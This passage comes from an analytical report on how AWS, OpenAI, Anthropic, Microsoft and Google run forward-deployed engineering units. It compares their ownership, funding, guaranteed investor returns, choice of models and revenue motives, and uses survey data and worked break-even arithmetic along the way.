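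The two companies also manage their people differently. Ted Mabrey of Palantir said in March 2026 that FDEs embody a rejection of "financialization and managerialism", according to a transcript by StationLM (2026). Amazon wants its senior FDE managers to set engagement models, delivery schedules, hiring standards and succession plans for 15 to 30 or more engineers. An organisation that plans to employ thousands probably needs such management, and customers may prefer it to Palantir's "fiefdoms". But it gives engineers less room to ignore the plan and build a new product, which Qureshi considered the most radical thing about Palantir.

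### The best reply

AWS could answer that Palantir adopted its method partly because software was expensive to write, and that writing it has since become cheaper. Palantir had to turn one customer's code into a general feature because rewriting it for the next customer took weeks. If agents can write record-matching code for each new insurer in an afternoon, AWS has less need for a product like Foundry. The distinction between the two kinds of engineer may also be fading. Meurer, who now leads agent engineering at the AI company Sierra, says that with coding agents, product engineers are also becoming responsible for customers' outcomes.

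This reply addresses building the code better than maintaining it. If a thousand insurers each have their own version of the same code, every version will need repairs when a model or a service changes, and Bai argues that the economics of the job depend on shared building blocks. Agents may eventually do the repairs too, but for now someone still has to find out about the garages, which took more of the FDE's effort at the insurer than the code did.

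AWS's other answer is to use "the software engineers who built our production AWS services", as Rashid put it to Haranas. Palantir needed Project Frontline to teach its product engineers about customers. An AWS engineer who helped build Bedrock and sees it fail at the insurer already knows the code and whom to ask for a change. That could let AWS turn what its engineers learn from customers into product changes faster than Palantir could for years.

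The advantage of having forward-deployed engineers who build AWS's services shrinks with each new engineer who has never worked on one. Amazon says "many" of its forward-deployed engineers build its AI services, but it is also hiring from outside, and partners will do much of the work. Engineers who built AWS's services may also be inclined to use them for every problem.

Sankar himself supplied some evidence for AWS's side. In the same interview, he said that during Hurricane Helene, soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division used Palantir's platform to build a common operating picture (a shared view of what is happening and where) without Palantir's involvement. He told the story to show how good the platform had become, but it also shows that users can take over the FDE's work once the product is mature enough.

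AWS is betting that its own products, with agents to write the code, have reached that point for most large companies. Palantir needed three or four years of complaints from the field to make Foundry reliable, and AWS's unit was only five months old in December 2026. If the unit's lessons do reach the product, AWS Context is a likely place for them to appear first. If pods keep finding lists like the insurer's list of garages, the developers of AWS Context would have a reason to make the software search for them.

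## How do OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google do it?

The motor insurer could take its claims agent to several providers besides AWS. OpenAI and Anthropic might send engineers from services companies they set up with outside investors in 2026, while Microsoft and Google would use staff from their own businesses. The engineers would probably do much the same daily work in each case, but the units differ in who owns them, which models they want the insurer to use, and how their parents make money once the agent is running.

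### OpenAI's own engineers

OpenAI had forward-deployed engineers (FDEs) before it had a separate company for them. Its in-house team had more than 100 people, according to *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, Zhao's (赵) Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report from the end of July 2026. Colin Jarvis, who runs the in-house programme, says a customer's team usually gets one to five FDEs, who stay for a few months to several years. Stays of that length are closer to Palantir's practice than to AWS's 45 days.

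The Spanish bank BBVA was an early customer. Its staff had worked for months on an application for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer showed them a different way to build it. The new design included a group of AI agents that only checked other agents' output. The application's accuracy rose from below 60% to 80%.

BBVA has a reason to praise the work because it later invested in OpenAI's deployment company. The application is also wrong a fifth of the time, so people still need to check it. But the case shows that an embedded engineer can also supply experience in building with AI models. BBVA's staff lacked that experience but already knew how credit risk worked, whereas Palantir's engineers at Airbus had to learn how the factory worked.

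### The OpenAI Deployment Company

On May 11, 2026, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators. The lead investor is TPG, a private equity firm. Private equity firms buy companies, try to make them more profitable and later sell them, so they can recommend a supplier to the many businesses they own. OpenAI says DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses.

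Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) puts DeployCo's value at $10 billion before the new investment. The investors' $4 billion therefore bought roughly 29% of a company worth $14 billion, and OpenAI kept the majority. Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times and Reuters, reported in April that OpenAI also holds shares with extra votes and was to invest $500 million at the start, with an option to add $1 billion later.

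DeployCo is a separate business unit, but OpenAI describes it as an extension of itself, whose engineers stay in touch with the researchers and can build for what future models will do. At the insurer, the engineers might design the agent to judge damage from photographs because they expect the next model to do this reliably. If they were right, the insurer would avoid a redesign, but otherwise part of its agent would be unreliable.

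### A guaranteed return

OpenAI's announcement left out what it had promised the investors. According to Axios, they get a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%, and there is a cap on their profits. Quartz describes the return as 17.5% a year for five years. If it compounds, the investors' $4 billion has to grow to about $9 billion:

$4 billion × 1.175⁵ ≈ $9.0 billion

Without compounding, the total would be $7.5 billion, so OpenAI has promised the investors at least $3.5 billion more than they put in. None of the companies had commented when Reuters reported on the deal, but the percentage is the same in both accounts.

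These terms make the investors more like high-interest lenders than ordinary shareholders. They should receive a minimum return, and in exchange they give up part of the gain if DeployCo does extremely well. OpenAI can expand without spending much of its own cash at first, but it will have to make up the difference if DeployCo earns too little from customers.

### Buying engineers

DeployCo got most of its first engineers by buying the firms they worked for. At the launch, OpenAI agreed to acquire Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 FDEs and deployment specialists. Tomoro had built AI systems for the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell.

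In July DeployCo agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reports that the deal brought the number of FDEs into the hundreds; OpenAI did not disclose the price. OpenAI is also lending DeployCo some engineers from its in-house team, and that team's former leader, Arnaud Fournier, is now DeployCo's chief technology officer.

Almost three months after the launch, DeployCo was still choosing its first customers, Zhao reports, and it preferred companies that had worked with OpenAI for a long time. It had far more money than it needed for salaries. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, 500 of them cost $150 million a year, and $4 billion would pay them for more than 26 years. OpenAI says it will use the money to expand and acquire more firms.

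Three of the investors, McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company, sell similar services. Axios offers a generous explanation for their investment, that they will learn about OpenAI's plans and can tell clients about them, and a cynical one, that OpenAI persuaded them to help pay for their own replacement. OpenAI has also put $150 million into a separate network of partners, including Boston Consulting Group and Accenture, that help it sell and install its products.

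Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thinks AI companies need this help because they lack direct access to boards and senior executives and cannot advise them in depth on changing the business. OpenAI replied that it regularly talks to boards about AI strategy. Even if it does, someone at the insurer still has to retrain the claims handlers and decide what the assessors will do when fewer claims reach them. A consultancy has more practice at that than a team of one to five engineers.

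### Anthropic's company for mid-sized firms

Anthropic's in-house FDEs belong to its Applied AI team. On May 4, 2026, a week before OpenAI launched DeployCo, Anthropic announced a services company with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. The venture is for mid-sized companies, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems, that have too few engineers to build and run advanced AI systems.

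A regional motor insurer would therefore be a suitable customer for the new company, while Anthropic would probably leave a global insurer to an integrator such as Accenture, Deloitte or PwC.

*Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic's joint venture has about $1.5 billion in committed capital. *AI: Frontier Labs’ FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a later Journal article, which says that Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each committed around $300 million. That would make Anthropic's contribution a fifth of the total. If its shareholding is in proportion, Anthropic has much less control over the venture than OpenAI has over DeployCo, but it also has less to lose, and there are no reports that it guaranteed anyone a return.

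In July the company took the name Ode with Anthropic. Hellman & Friedman (2026) says Ode's core is a team from Fractional AI, an AI services firm acquired in May, and engineers from Anthropic. Fractional's founders, Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, run Ode as chief executive and chief technology officer. Fractional had been an OpenAI partner for 11 months before the acquisition, according to MarketScale.

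Ode grew from 100 engineers in July to roughly 160 in late August. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* that Ode also bought a consultancy in August, its first acquisition since launching in July. The consultancy was Casper Studios, and Taylor said the two companies had already worked on several projects together, according to Simplify's *Ode with Anthropic*.

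A Blackstone executive compared Ode's staff to "special forces" rather than a large army. But *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) quotes Taylor telling TechCrunch that it was "pretty easy to imagine this as a trillion-dollar company someday". In at least one project, Ode's engineers work in pods of three. If they did so for every customer, 160 engineers could serve about 53 customers at a time. To become anywhere near as large as Taylor imagines, Ode would need far more engineers, or software that does most of their work.

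### Customers that belong to the investors

Ode's investors also supply some of its customers. Its initial customers are independent companies and companies in the investment firms' portfolios, according to the founders' joint announcement, published by GIC (2026), a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund that invested in Ode. Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, said he wanted to bring Anthropic's technology to businesses "in our portfolio and beyond".

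One of these is Chamberlain Group, a Blackstone-owned maker of garage-door openers. According to Parekh, Ode's engineers are helping it build a "digital doorman", which uses cameras to recognise familiar faces and tell people when a package has arrived. Chamberlain expects this line of business to bring in $500 million a year by 2030. Before it worked with Ode, it had expected at most $160 million. The higher forecast also depends on how many households want a camera on their garage. At two accounting firms, Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly, Ode's engineers are studying how auditors work so that AI agents can take over some of the steps.

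Blackstone can gain twice from the work at Chamberlain, once through its share of Ode and again if Chamberlain becomes more valuable. It can therefore accept a low profit on Ode's fees. An owner can also remove the kinds of obstacles that held up Palantir's engineers for months. If Chamberlain's IT department refused access to its data, Blackstone could appeal to the chief executive.

However, these customers are weak evidence of demand, because a company whose owner has invested in Ode is not choosing freely between Ode, AWS and Accenture. DeployCo's investors have similar influence over the businesses they own. Goldman Sachs invested in both ventures, so it can gain whichever one its companies choose.

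Six months after the launches, it was still unsettled how customers would pay. In November, The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that private equity firms and AI companies were still working out what to charge and how to hire enough engineers. Payment by results would suit a project like Chamberlain's better than an audit, because subscriptions can be counted, while the benefit of an audit might be a prevented error, which is hard to measure.

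Anthropic is planning a similar company in Europe. *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic will own the company together with Hg, a private equity firm in London. They expect to launch it by the end of 2026 with offices in London and Berlin. It will work for companies Hg owns and for others, mainly in business software and other white-collar industries. Anthropic will pay for its share from its own funds. Hg already employs about 150 AI specialists to help the companies it owns, and one source expects the new firm to work alongside them. Anthropic and Hg declined to comment.

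### Microsoft's Frontier Company

On July 2, 2026, two days after the AWS launch, Microsoft announced the Microsoft Frontier Company, with $2.5 billion and 6,000 people. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, promised it would be the industry's largest and most capable engineering organisation of its kind.

Despite its name, Microsoft's Frontier Company is not a separate company. In *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the ‘Frontier Company’*, Foley (2026) reports from her sources that it looks like a makeover of Microsoft's consulting services, cloud architects and some other existing groups. It has its own president, Rodrigo Kede Lima, and is responsible for its own finances. Foley also found it unclear whether the $2.5 billion was new money or came from existing consulting budgets.

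The 6,000 are not all engineers either. Microsoft calls them "industry and engineering experts", and Foley counts salespeople among them, but *Microsoft’s Frontier push aims to turn AI spending into measurable returns* (Estrada, 2026) describes all 6,000 as forward-deployed engineers. At $300,000 each, they would cost $1.8 billion a year, so $2.5 billion would last less than a year and a half. Like AWS's $1 billion, the sum makes more sense if another budget covers much of the payroll.

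In Microsoft's first example, its engineers helped the London Stock Exchange Group add AI to Workspace, a program for finance professionals, so that users can ask complicated questions and get answers from both databases and documents. The engineers repeatedly improved the system using clients' feedback and tests with users. Microsoft also names Unilever, Novo Nordisk and the dairy cooperative Land O'Lakes as customers. For other customers, it will rely heavily on integrators such as Accenture, Capgemini and PwC.

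One of the unit's slogans is "No Pilots. Scale from Day One." For the insurer, that would mean skipping the 200 old claims and planning from the start for all 200,000 a year. This avoids a pilot that never leads to anything, but the engineers would still have to test the agent before it paid anyone.

Lane Shelton, an adviser at Directions on Microsoft, the research firm where Foley works, expects Microsoft to recover its costs by charging customers for their use of its AI services. "Free deployment is the customer acquisition cost," he says. He says Microsoft did the same when it helped companies move their systems to Azure, its cloud. He also warns customers that the engineer who helps design their AI systems is building them around "Microsoft's roadmap."

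Microsoft presents itself as neutral between models. Customers can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or others, including open-source ones. Microsoft also promises not to train models on customers' data in ways that would make a customer's particular strengths available to everyone. That does not rule out all training on the data, so the insurer's lawyers should read the contract.

### Google Cloud, and who was first

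Like AWS, Google Cloud has its own FDEs and a fund for partners, which is worth $750 million. Google also trains Gemini, one of the leading families of models, so it can earn money from both the model and the computers that run it.

Google Cloud already offered a version of Palantir's method when AWS launched its unit, according to Bensinger's Reuters report on the launch. Orosz had also written in May about the demand for FDEs at Google. The Next Web's claim that AWS was the first cloud giant to copy the method is therefore wrong as stated. AWS can claim only that it announced its unit two days before Microsoft did.

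The order of the announcements is also a poor guide to who did the work first, because AWS formed its unit from existing staff and Microsoft apparently did the same. In 2026 both companies gave the work a fashionable name and a large budget.

### Owners, money and models

| Provider | Who owns the unit | Who funds it | Main customers | Models it installs | What the parent earns afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
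| AWS | Amazon | Amazon, $1 billion at first | Organisations ready for production, especially in regulated fields | Several companies' models | Usage revenue from computing, storage and models |
| OpenAI (DeployCo) | OpenAI holds the majority | Mostly outside investors, over $4 billion | At first, long-standing OpenAI customers | OpenAI's | Usage revenue from models, plus DeployCo's profits after the investors' return |
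| Anthropic (Ode) | Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and others | The owners, about $1.5 billion | Mid-sized firms, some belonging to the investors | Claude first, rivals' if necessary | Usage revenue from Claude, plus a share of Ode's profits |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft, $2.5 billion | Large companies directly, others also through partners | The customer's choice | Usage revenue from its cloud and AI services |
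| Google Cloud | Google | Google, with $750 million for partners | Google Cloud's customers | Gemini and others on its cloud | Usage revenue from computing and models |

Each unit's choice of models depends on what its parent company sells. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* puts the chance that DeployCo would install an Anthropic model, even a better one, at "nil". It predicts that executives will worry about lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a vendor once a company's systems and data depend on it.

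Ode has more freedom because Anthropic does not own all of it. Dina describes its founders' "Claude-first" approach as using Anthropic's models where possible and rivals' models otherwise. An Ode executive compared choosing a model to picking a programming language. But Anthropic set up the company to bring Claude into its customers' most important operations, and Fractional's partnership with OpenAI ended as soon as Ode's founders bought the firm. Ode will probably use a rival's model for the occasional task that Claude does badly, but it seems very unlikely to build a whole system without Claude.

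AWS and Microsoft can be neutral about models because they earn money from the computing whichever model the customer picks, but they want the system to run on their own clouds. If AWS builds the claims agent, the insurer could later replace Claude with an OpenAI model fairly easily, but moving the agent and its data to Azure would take much more work. If DeployCo builds it, the insurer may have a choice of clouds, since AWS now sells OpenAI's models too, but would find it harder to change the model. The insurer should therefore consider whether it is more likely to want to change the model or the cloud.

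Ownership also determines who pays when a fixed-price job takes longer than planned. AWS would bear the whole loss, while Ode's owners would share it. At DeployCo, the investors' minimum return limits their share of the loss, so OpenAI would eventually bear most of it.

### Amazon's three relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic

Amazon competes with DeployCo and Ode for customers, but it also invests in Anthropic and OpenAI and supplies both. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by 2025, according to *Amazon loses AWS generative AI boss as tech talent shuffle heats up*, a Reuters story carried by Tiger Brokers. It provided another $5 billion of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

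That month, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made investment and infrastructure deals with Amazon worth billions of dollars. Both have committed to renting large amounts of capacity on Trainium, the AI chip Amazon designed as an alternative to Nvidia's.

AWS has offered Anthropic's Claude for years, and in April 2026 it gained the right to sell OpenAI's models to its cloud customers for the first time, according to The Information. That month it also promoted its own version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Amazon trains its own models too, called Nova.

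The insurer's choice of engineers would affect Amazon differently in each case:

- **An AWS pod builds the agent with Claude.** The insurer pays AWS for the computing and for the model, and Anthropic receives a share. Amazon also benefits as an investor in Anthropic.
- **Ode builds it and the insurer buys Claude directly from Anthropic.** Anthropic may spend some of that money on renting Amazon's chips, but it has also committed to spending $200 billion on Google's cloud and chips. AWS earns nothing directly from the insurer unless its data or other systems run there.
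- **DeployCo builds it with OpenAI's models.** Amazon can again gain as an investor and a supplier of chips, and AWS gets the insurer's business only if the agent runs on its cloud.
- **Microsoft builds it with Claude on Azure.** Azure gets the computing revenue, and Amazon gains little beyond a slight benefit to its stake in Anthropic.

Amazon therefore profits a little when some of its rivals succeed, so it has less reason to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic than with Microsoft. But it earns most when its own engineers do the work, and they are also the most likely to put the insurer's next agent, and the data it needs, on AWS.

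## Why did cloud and model providers turn to embedded engineers?

FDE hiring was growing fast before AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic announced their units. LinkedIn found that these jobs grew 42-fold between 2023 and 2025, while AI engineer jobs grew 13-fold, according to techscoop's *Why Forward Deployed Engineers Are Becoming the Delivery Layer for Enterprise AI*. The growth started from a small base. Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026) reports that the job site Indeed had 643 FDE postings in April 2025 and 5,330 a year later. In mid-May 2026, Google alone had 1,513 openings, longform.social reports. OpenAI had only 31, but it was about to gain engineers by buying their employers.

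Some of this growth is relabelling. According to LeadDev, the title is spreading faster than any clear definition of it, and Palantir calls most copies "a half measure". But the providers have also committed billions of dollars, which relabelling alone would not require.

Providers usually say they embed engineers because customers need help. That explains why the motor insurer would want engineers on site, but the insurer could hire its own or pay a consultancy. The providers must also expect to gain something by employing the engineers themselves.

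### Projects that never reached production

AWS chief executive Matt Garman described the customers' problem in the Platformer interview *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. Two or three years earlier, almost every company had told its staff to experiment with AI. Employees built chatbots and other tools that worked but brought little business value, because nobody had planned what the experiments should achieve. Companies that then tried to put an idea into production had to work out which data an agent could see, what it was allowed to do, which regulations applied and whether the savings would exceed the cost.

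Surveys published in 2026 suggest that many companies got stuck at this point, but they disagree about how many. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* surveyed more than 3,200 business and IT leaders directly involved in their companies' AI projects. Only 25% said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production. The other 75% may still have had plenty in production. A company that tries ten ideas and puts the best three into production falls below the 40% mark, though it may be doing well. More than half of respondents (54%) expected to reach that mark within three to six months.

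Surveys by companies that sell AI tools vary even more. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that 65% of enterprises surveyed by CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, were already using them. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, surveyed 1,100 developers and technology chiefs and found that only 10% were scaling agents in production. Both figures could be right, because a company counts as using agents even if only one team does, and scaling them in production is much harder.

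Both results also suit the companies that published them. In DigitalOcean's survey, 49% of respondents named the high cost of running models as the main obstacle, a problem DigitalOcean says it is working to solve. If cost is the main obstacle, an embedded engineer can help only by designing agents that make fewer or cheaper model calls.

### The 95% figure from 2025

A more dramatic figure had already spread in August 2025 from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), which reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. The researchers worked with Project NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) research project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300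 publicly disclosed AI projects.

The 95% refers to AI tools made for a specific task. The researchers estimated that 60% of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The 95% therefore includes the 40% of organisations that had never evaluated one of these tools, and another 40% that had evaluated one but never tried it. Among organisations that ran a pilot, the success rate was much higher:

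5% ÷ 20% = 25%

A failure rate of three in four is still high, but companies run pilots partly to find out what doesn't work. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT had a far higher success rate in the same study, at 80%, because half of the organisations had piloted one and 40% had implemented one.

The study also defines success in two ways. In the main text, a tool succeeded if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it had to get beyond the pilot phase with measurable results, and the researchers looked at returns six months after the pilot. A company whose tool took a year to produce returns could therefore count as a failure, and so could one that never measured the benefit. If the 5% comes from the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them.

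The researchers admit many of these limits and call their figures "directionally accurate". They also had a framework to promote, NANDA's own, which they recommend as part of the solution. News coverage made the number harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) gave different sample sizes, 150 interviews and 350 employees, and described the successful 5% as pilots that achieved rapid revenue growth.

The study also found that tools companies developed with an outside vendor reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools they built themselves, which supports the case for outside engineers. But the researchers warn that companies that choose outside partners may differ in other ways, such as their technical skill or how carefully they buy. The 67% figure also includes tools from vendors that never sent anyone to the customer's office.

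By 2026, the situation had changed. Garman told Platformer that he had asked a room of roughly 100 chief information officers whether they were getting a clearly positive return on AI or had a path to a high one within a couple of months, and about 90% raised their hands. This is weak evidence, because they were answering a supplier in public and could count returns they had not yet received. But Amazon (2026) also reports that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Amazon Bedrock in the third quarter of 2026 as they had a year earlier.

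Customers wanted help because their projects had stalled, but that doesn't explain the providers' timing well. The problem was at least two years old when the providers announced their units, and by then more projects were succeeding. The providers probably hoped to speed up a market that had begun to work.

### The cost of adapting a business

The economists Bresnahan and Greenstein studied a similar delay thirty years earlier. *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996) uses the term "co-invention" for the experiments and discoveries through which users make a new technology valuable. For example, after a vendor invents the computer, a bank still has to work out what its customers will do at a cash machine and what its branches are then for.

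Bresnahan and Greenstein studied why large organisations were slow to move from mainframes (big central computers) to client/server systems, in which desktop computers share the work with servers over a network. Prototypes had shown the advantages by the late 1980s, and technologists expected a fairly quick change, but it took much longer. The economists tested several explanations for the delay, using surveys that covered more than half of the large-scale computing users in the United States.

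Changing systems cost organisations more when their applications were complex or unlike anyone else's. They had to reorganise their work around the new system, and the software tools they could buy did little to reduce the cost. The data did not support two popular theories, that vendors had locked their customers in and that computer departments were obstructing the change.

The insurer's list of trusted garages is one such peculiarity. A model provider can sell the insurer an AI model that reads accident reports, but it can't sell decisions about whether to pay trusted garages without an assessor's review, who is responsible for mistakes, or what the assessors should do instead.

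AWS's chief marketing officer, Julia White, described the same problem in December 2026. She said customers had spent the past year "shoving" AI and agents into existing processes without getting much better results (Millward, 2026, *AWS re:Invent 2026*). She advised them to start from a blank paper and ask what they would build now. If the insurer added an agent to its old process, the agent might request an assessor within seconds, but the driver would still wait a week for the assessor to come. White had a commercial reason to say this, since she was explaining why customers need AWS's partners, but her account agrees with the older evidence.

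Co-invention explains why a better model isn't enough by itself, but not why the vendor should do the remaining work. In the 1990s, users did much of this work themselves, with help from an industry of integrators and consultancies. A vendor that sends its own engineers takes on part of the cost, so it must expect something in return.

### What AWS could earn from usage

The most obvious return is usage revenue. Suppose AWS sends six engineers to the insurer for 45 days and charges nothing for them. Each costs $400,000 a year, including travel and overheads. That is probably generous, since the median advertised salary for FDEs is about $188,000, though Fore reports that pay for some roles at Anthropic can reach $400,000. The visit costs AWS:

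6 × $400,000 × 45/365 ≈ $296,000

In the second quarter of 2026, AWS had an operating margin of 39.4%, according to The Information. In other words, it kept 39.4 cents of each dollar of revenue after its operating costs. If it earns the same margin on the insurer's added spending, it recovers the cost of the engineers once that spending reaches:

$296,000 ÷ 0.394 ≈ $750,000

The insurer handles 200,000 claims a year, so that would be $3.75 per claim over one year or $1.25 over three. At the 38.7% margin from the third-quarter results, the amount would be almost the same, about $765,000. Any fee the insurer pays for the engineers lowers the amount. On the same basis, AWS would recover its $1 billion from about $2.5 billion of added sales, roughly what it sells in five days.

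But AWS's average margin may be a poor guide to what it earns from a new customer project. The average covers everything from storage to AI models, and AI may still be less profitable than the rest. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in July that the AI business was "a little bit ahead" of the path that core cloud margins had followed, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026). The core cloud business took years to reach its present margin.

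Contracts with model providers complicate this further. When AWS sells Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the computing and also hands over half of the gross profit that is left, according to a report by The Information that Parekh quotes. AWS's profit on such a sale could be well above or below its average. The break-even point changes a lot with the margin:

| AWS's margin on the added spending | Spending needed to recover $296,000 |
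| --- | --- |
| 20% | $1.48 million |
| 39.4% | $0.75 million |
| 60% | $0.49 million |

AWS should also count only what the insurer would not have spent without the engineers. If the insurer would have spent half of the money anyway, its total spending has to reach $1.5 million. If one project in three brings in nothing, each successful one has to add about $1.1 million to cover the failures.

### Why sell more when capacity is short?

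AWS already had more demand than it could serve when it launched the unit. Jassy told investors in July that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that he said in October that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon installed it. If the insurer's agent runs on chips that another customer would have rented, AWS gains little from the extra usage. AWS would hardly need to pay engineers to create demand if it only wanted to sell more computing in 2026.

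Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital investments in 2026, mostly for AI data centres, and in the year to September it spent $42.4 billion more cash than it took in. According to CRN, Jassy justified the investment by saying that servers pay for themselves in less than three years and that data centres can earn money for more than 30. Amazon therefore needs customers long after the shortage ends, and an insurer that handles its claims on AWS would probably still be using it then.

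Besides using scarce AI chips, the insurer's agent would search databases, store documents and run ordinary programs. Garman calls agents "the super users of the cloud" in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift* (Furrier, 2026). An agent can send hundreds or thousands of queries at once, while a human analyst asks one question and reads the answer before thinking of the next.

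Even so, the first project at each customer would barely affect AWS's sales. Jassy forecasts growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and 40% of $184 billion in annual revenue is about $74 billion. A unit of 2,000 people might complete about 1,000 projects a year if each took 90 days. If each project added $750,000 of annual spending, together they would supply about 1% of that growth. Each would have to add more than $7 million for them to supply a tenth of it.

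Usage revenue therefore justifies the unit's cost fairly easily, but it is significant for AWS only if the first agent leads to many others. That fits AWS's interest in "strategic" customers and its instruction to engineers to look for more work before they leave. The Next Web expects AWS to recover its money through larger cloud contracts that customers are less likely to end.

### Competition for the customer

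Anthropic, OpenAI, AWS and Microsoft announced their units within 60 days of each other. Customers' needs did not change that suddenly, so the companies were probably reacting to each other as well as to their customers.

Cloud and model providers have good reason to compete to work most closely with the customer. Jassy predicts that within a few years at least half a dozen models will be about equally good. If so, the insurer will have less reason to choose a supplier based on its model, and engineers who already know the insurer's three old systems will have more influence over what it buys. Neely expects a decent model that comes with an on-site team to beat the best model without one. OpenAI and Anthropic would want to win customers while their models still have an advantage. AWS would want to stop either of them from becoming the company the insurer calls first.

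Buyers had also suggested a deadline. *The GenAI Divide* reported that seventeen executives responsible for procurement expected companies to commit to AI suppliers within about 18 months of mid-2025, or by around the end of 2026. The chief information officer of a financial company said it was comparing five products and would find switching prohibitively expensive once one of them had learned its workflows. If the providers heard the same from their customers, they had a reason to hurry.

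But competition can't fully explain the work itself, although it explains the dates and the large sums better. AWS had been doing similar work for three years. Google was already advertising more than 1,500 positions the week OpenAI launched its company, so it must have started planning earlier. AWS also told The Next Web that it still expected to work with OpenAI's and Anthropic's engineers.

### Lessons for the product

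Palantir embedded engineers mainly to learn what to build. AWS could use such lessons too, because Jassy sees "a very substantial opportunity" in making its own agentic applications. Platformer notes that AWS already sells agents that can recruit, write code and process claims. A pod that had built claims agents for three insurers would know which parts the agents had in common and which parts a standard product would get wrong.

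AWS has begun to sell products that could do some of a pod's work. One is Bedrock Managed Agents, a service powered by OpenAI that is meant to help companies build production agents faster. Amazon released it for public testing in the second half of 2026 but does not say that the idea came from its field engineers.

AWS's reliance on partners counts against this explanation. A company that mainly wanted to learn would reserve the most instructive projects for its own staff and be reluctant to let partners keep the tools they develop. Learning probably matters more to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have less experience of how large companies work. For AWS, it looks more like a hoped-for benefit than the reason for spending $1 billion.

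### Cheaper custom software

Coding agents have also made embedded work cheaper. Suppose a project used to take 100 days of an engineer's time, 60 for writing and testing code and 40 for learning the business, getting access to data and persuading people. If agents make the coding 4.5 times faster, which is AWS's figure for its most AI-dependent teams, the project takes:

60 ÷ 4.5 + 40 ≈ 53 days

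The cost falls by almost half, so a vendor can offer custom work to customers who could not have justified it before. Work with people still takes 40 days, however fast coding becomes, so its share of the project rises from two fifths to about three quarters. This makes it more useful for the engineer to sit near the customer.

Consistent with this example, Garman says most of Amazon's own engineers no longer write code by hand. He says some teams spend less time on coding than on anything else, and more on deciding what to build and finding out whether customers use it.

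This explanation fits the 2026 launch dates, when coding agents had become very capable, but it does not explain why FDE jobs were already growing quickly between 2023 and 2025, when the tools were much weaker. Cheaper code also helps the insurer's own programmers and any consultancy it hires, so it makes custom AI projects more common regardless of who does them.

### How to tell the motives apart

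Any of these motives could lead a provider to send engineers to the insurer, but each would lead it to choose different customers and run the projects differently.

| Main motive | What a provider would do | What AWS has done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usage revenue | Choose customers by their likely future spending and accept a loss on the engineers | Sought "strategic" customers, offered credits and decided to tie partners' incentives to AWS revenue from 2027 |
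| Competition | Go first to customers that rivals are courting, even for small projects | Launched weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic, but continued to work with both |
| Product lessons | Keep unusual projects in-house and give field engineers power over products | Asked engineers to report lessons, but let partners keep their tools |
| Cheaper code | Use smaller teams and accept smaller customers | Had agents write much of the code, but still sent five or six people |

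AWS's behaviour best fits the explanation that it wants usage revenue, as long as it is looking several years ahead. The incentive payments are strong evidence for this, because AWS will reward partners for the revenue they bring it when it could have rewarded them for their customers' results. Competition probably explains why AWS acted in June 2026.

Figures that AWS has not published would be better evidence. If customers' fees cover the full cost of the engineers, AWS doesn't need extra usage to justify them. If the fees don't, it would help to compare how much customers spend on AWS a year after a pod leaves with how much similar customers that never had one spend. It would also help to know how AWS would respond to an insurer that wanted to run its claims agent mainly on Microsoft's cloud. A provider interested in product lessons might accept the job, while one that wanted to sell computing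 would probably decline.

OpenAI has a different mix of motives. Because of its guarantee to DeployCo's investors, it needs the engineers' own work to make money and can't treat them only as a way to sell more model calls.

### Will better models reduce the need?

Better models could replace much of what FDEs do. Models already write the code, and AWS Context infers how a company's databases fit together. *The GenAI Divide* attributed most failures to AI tools that didn't remember feedback or adapt to a company's way of working. If that is right, models with better memory would fix much of the problem without an engineer on site. The need for FDEs would then be temporary, as Neely thinks it may be.

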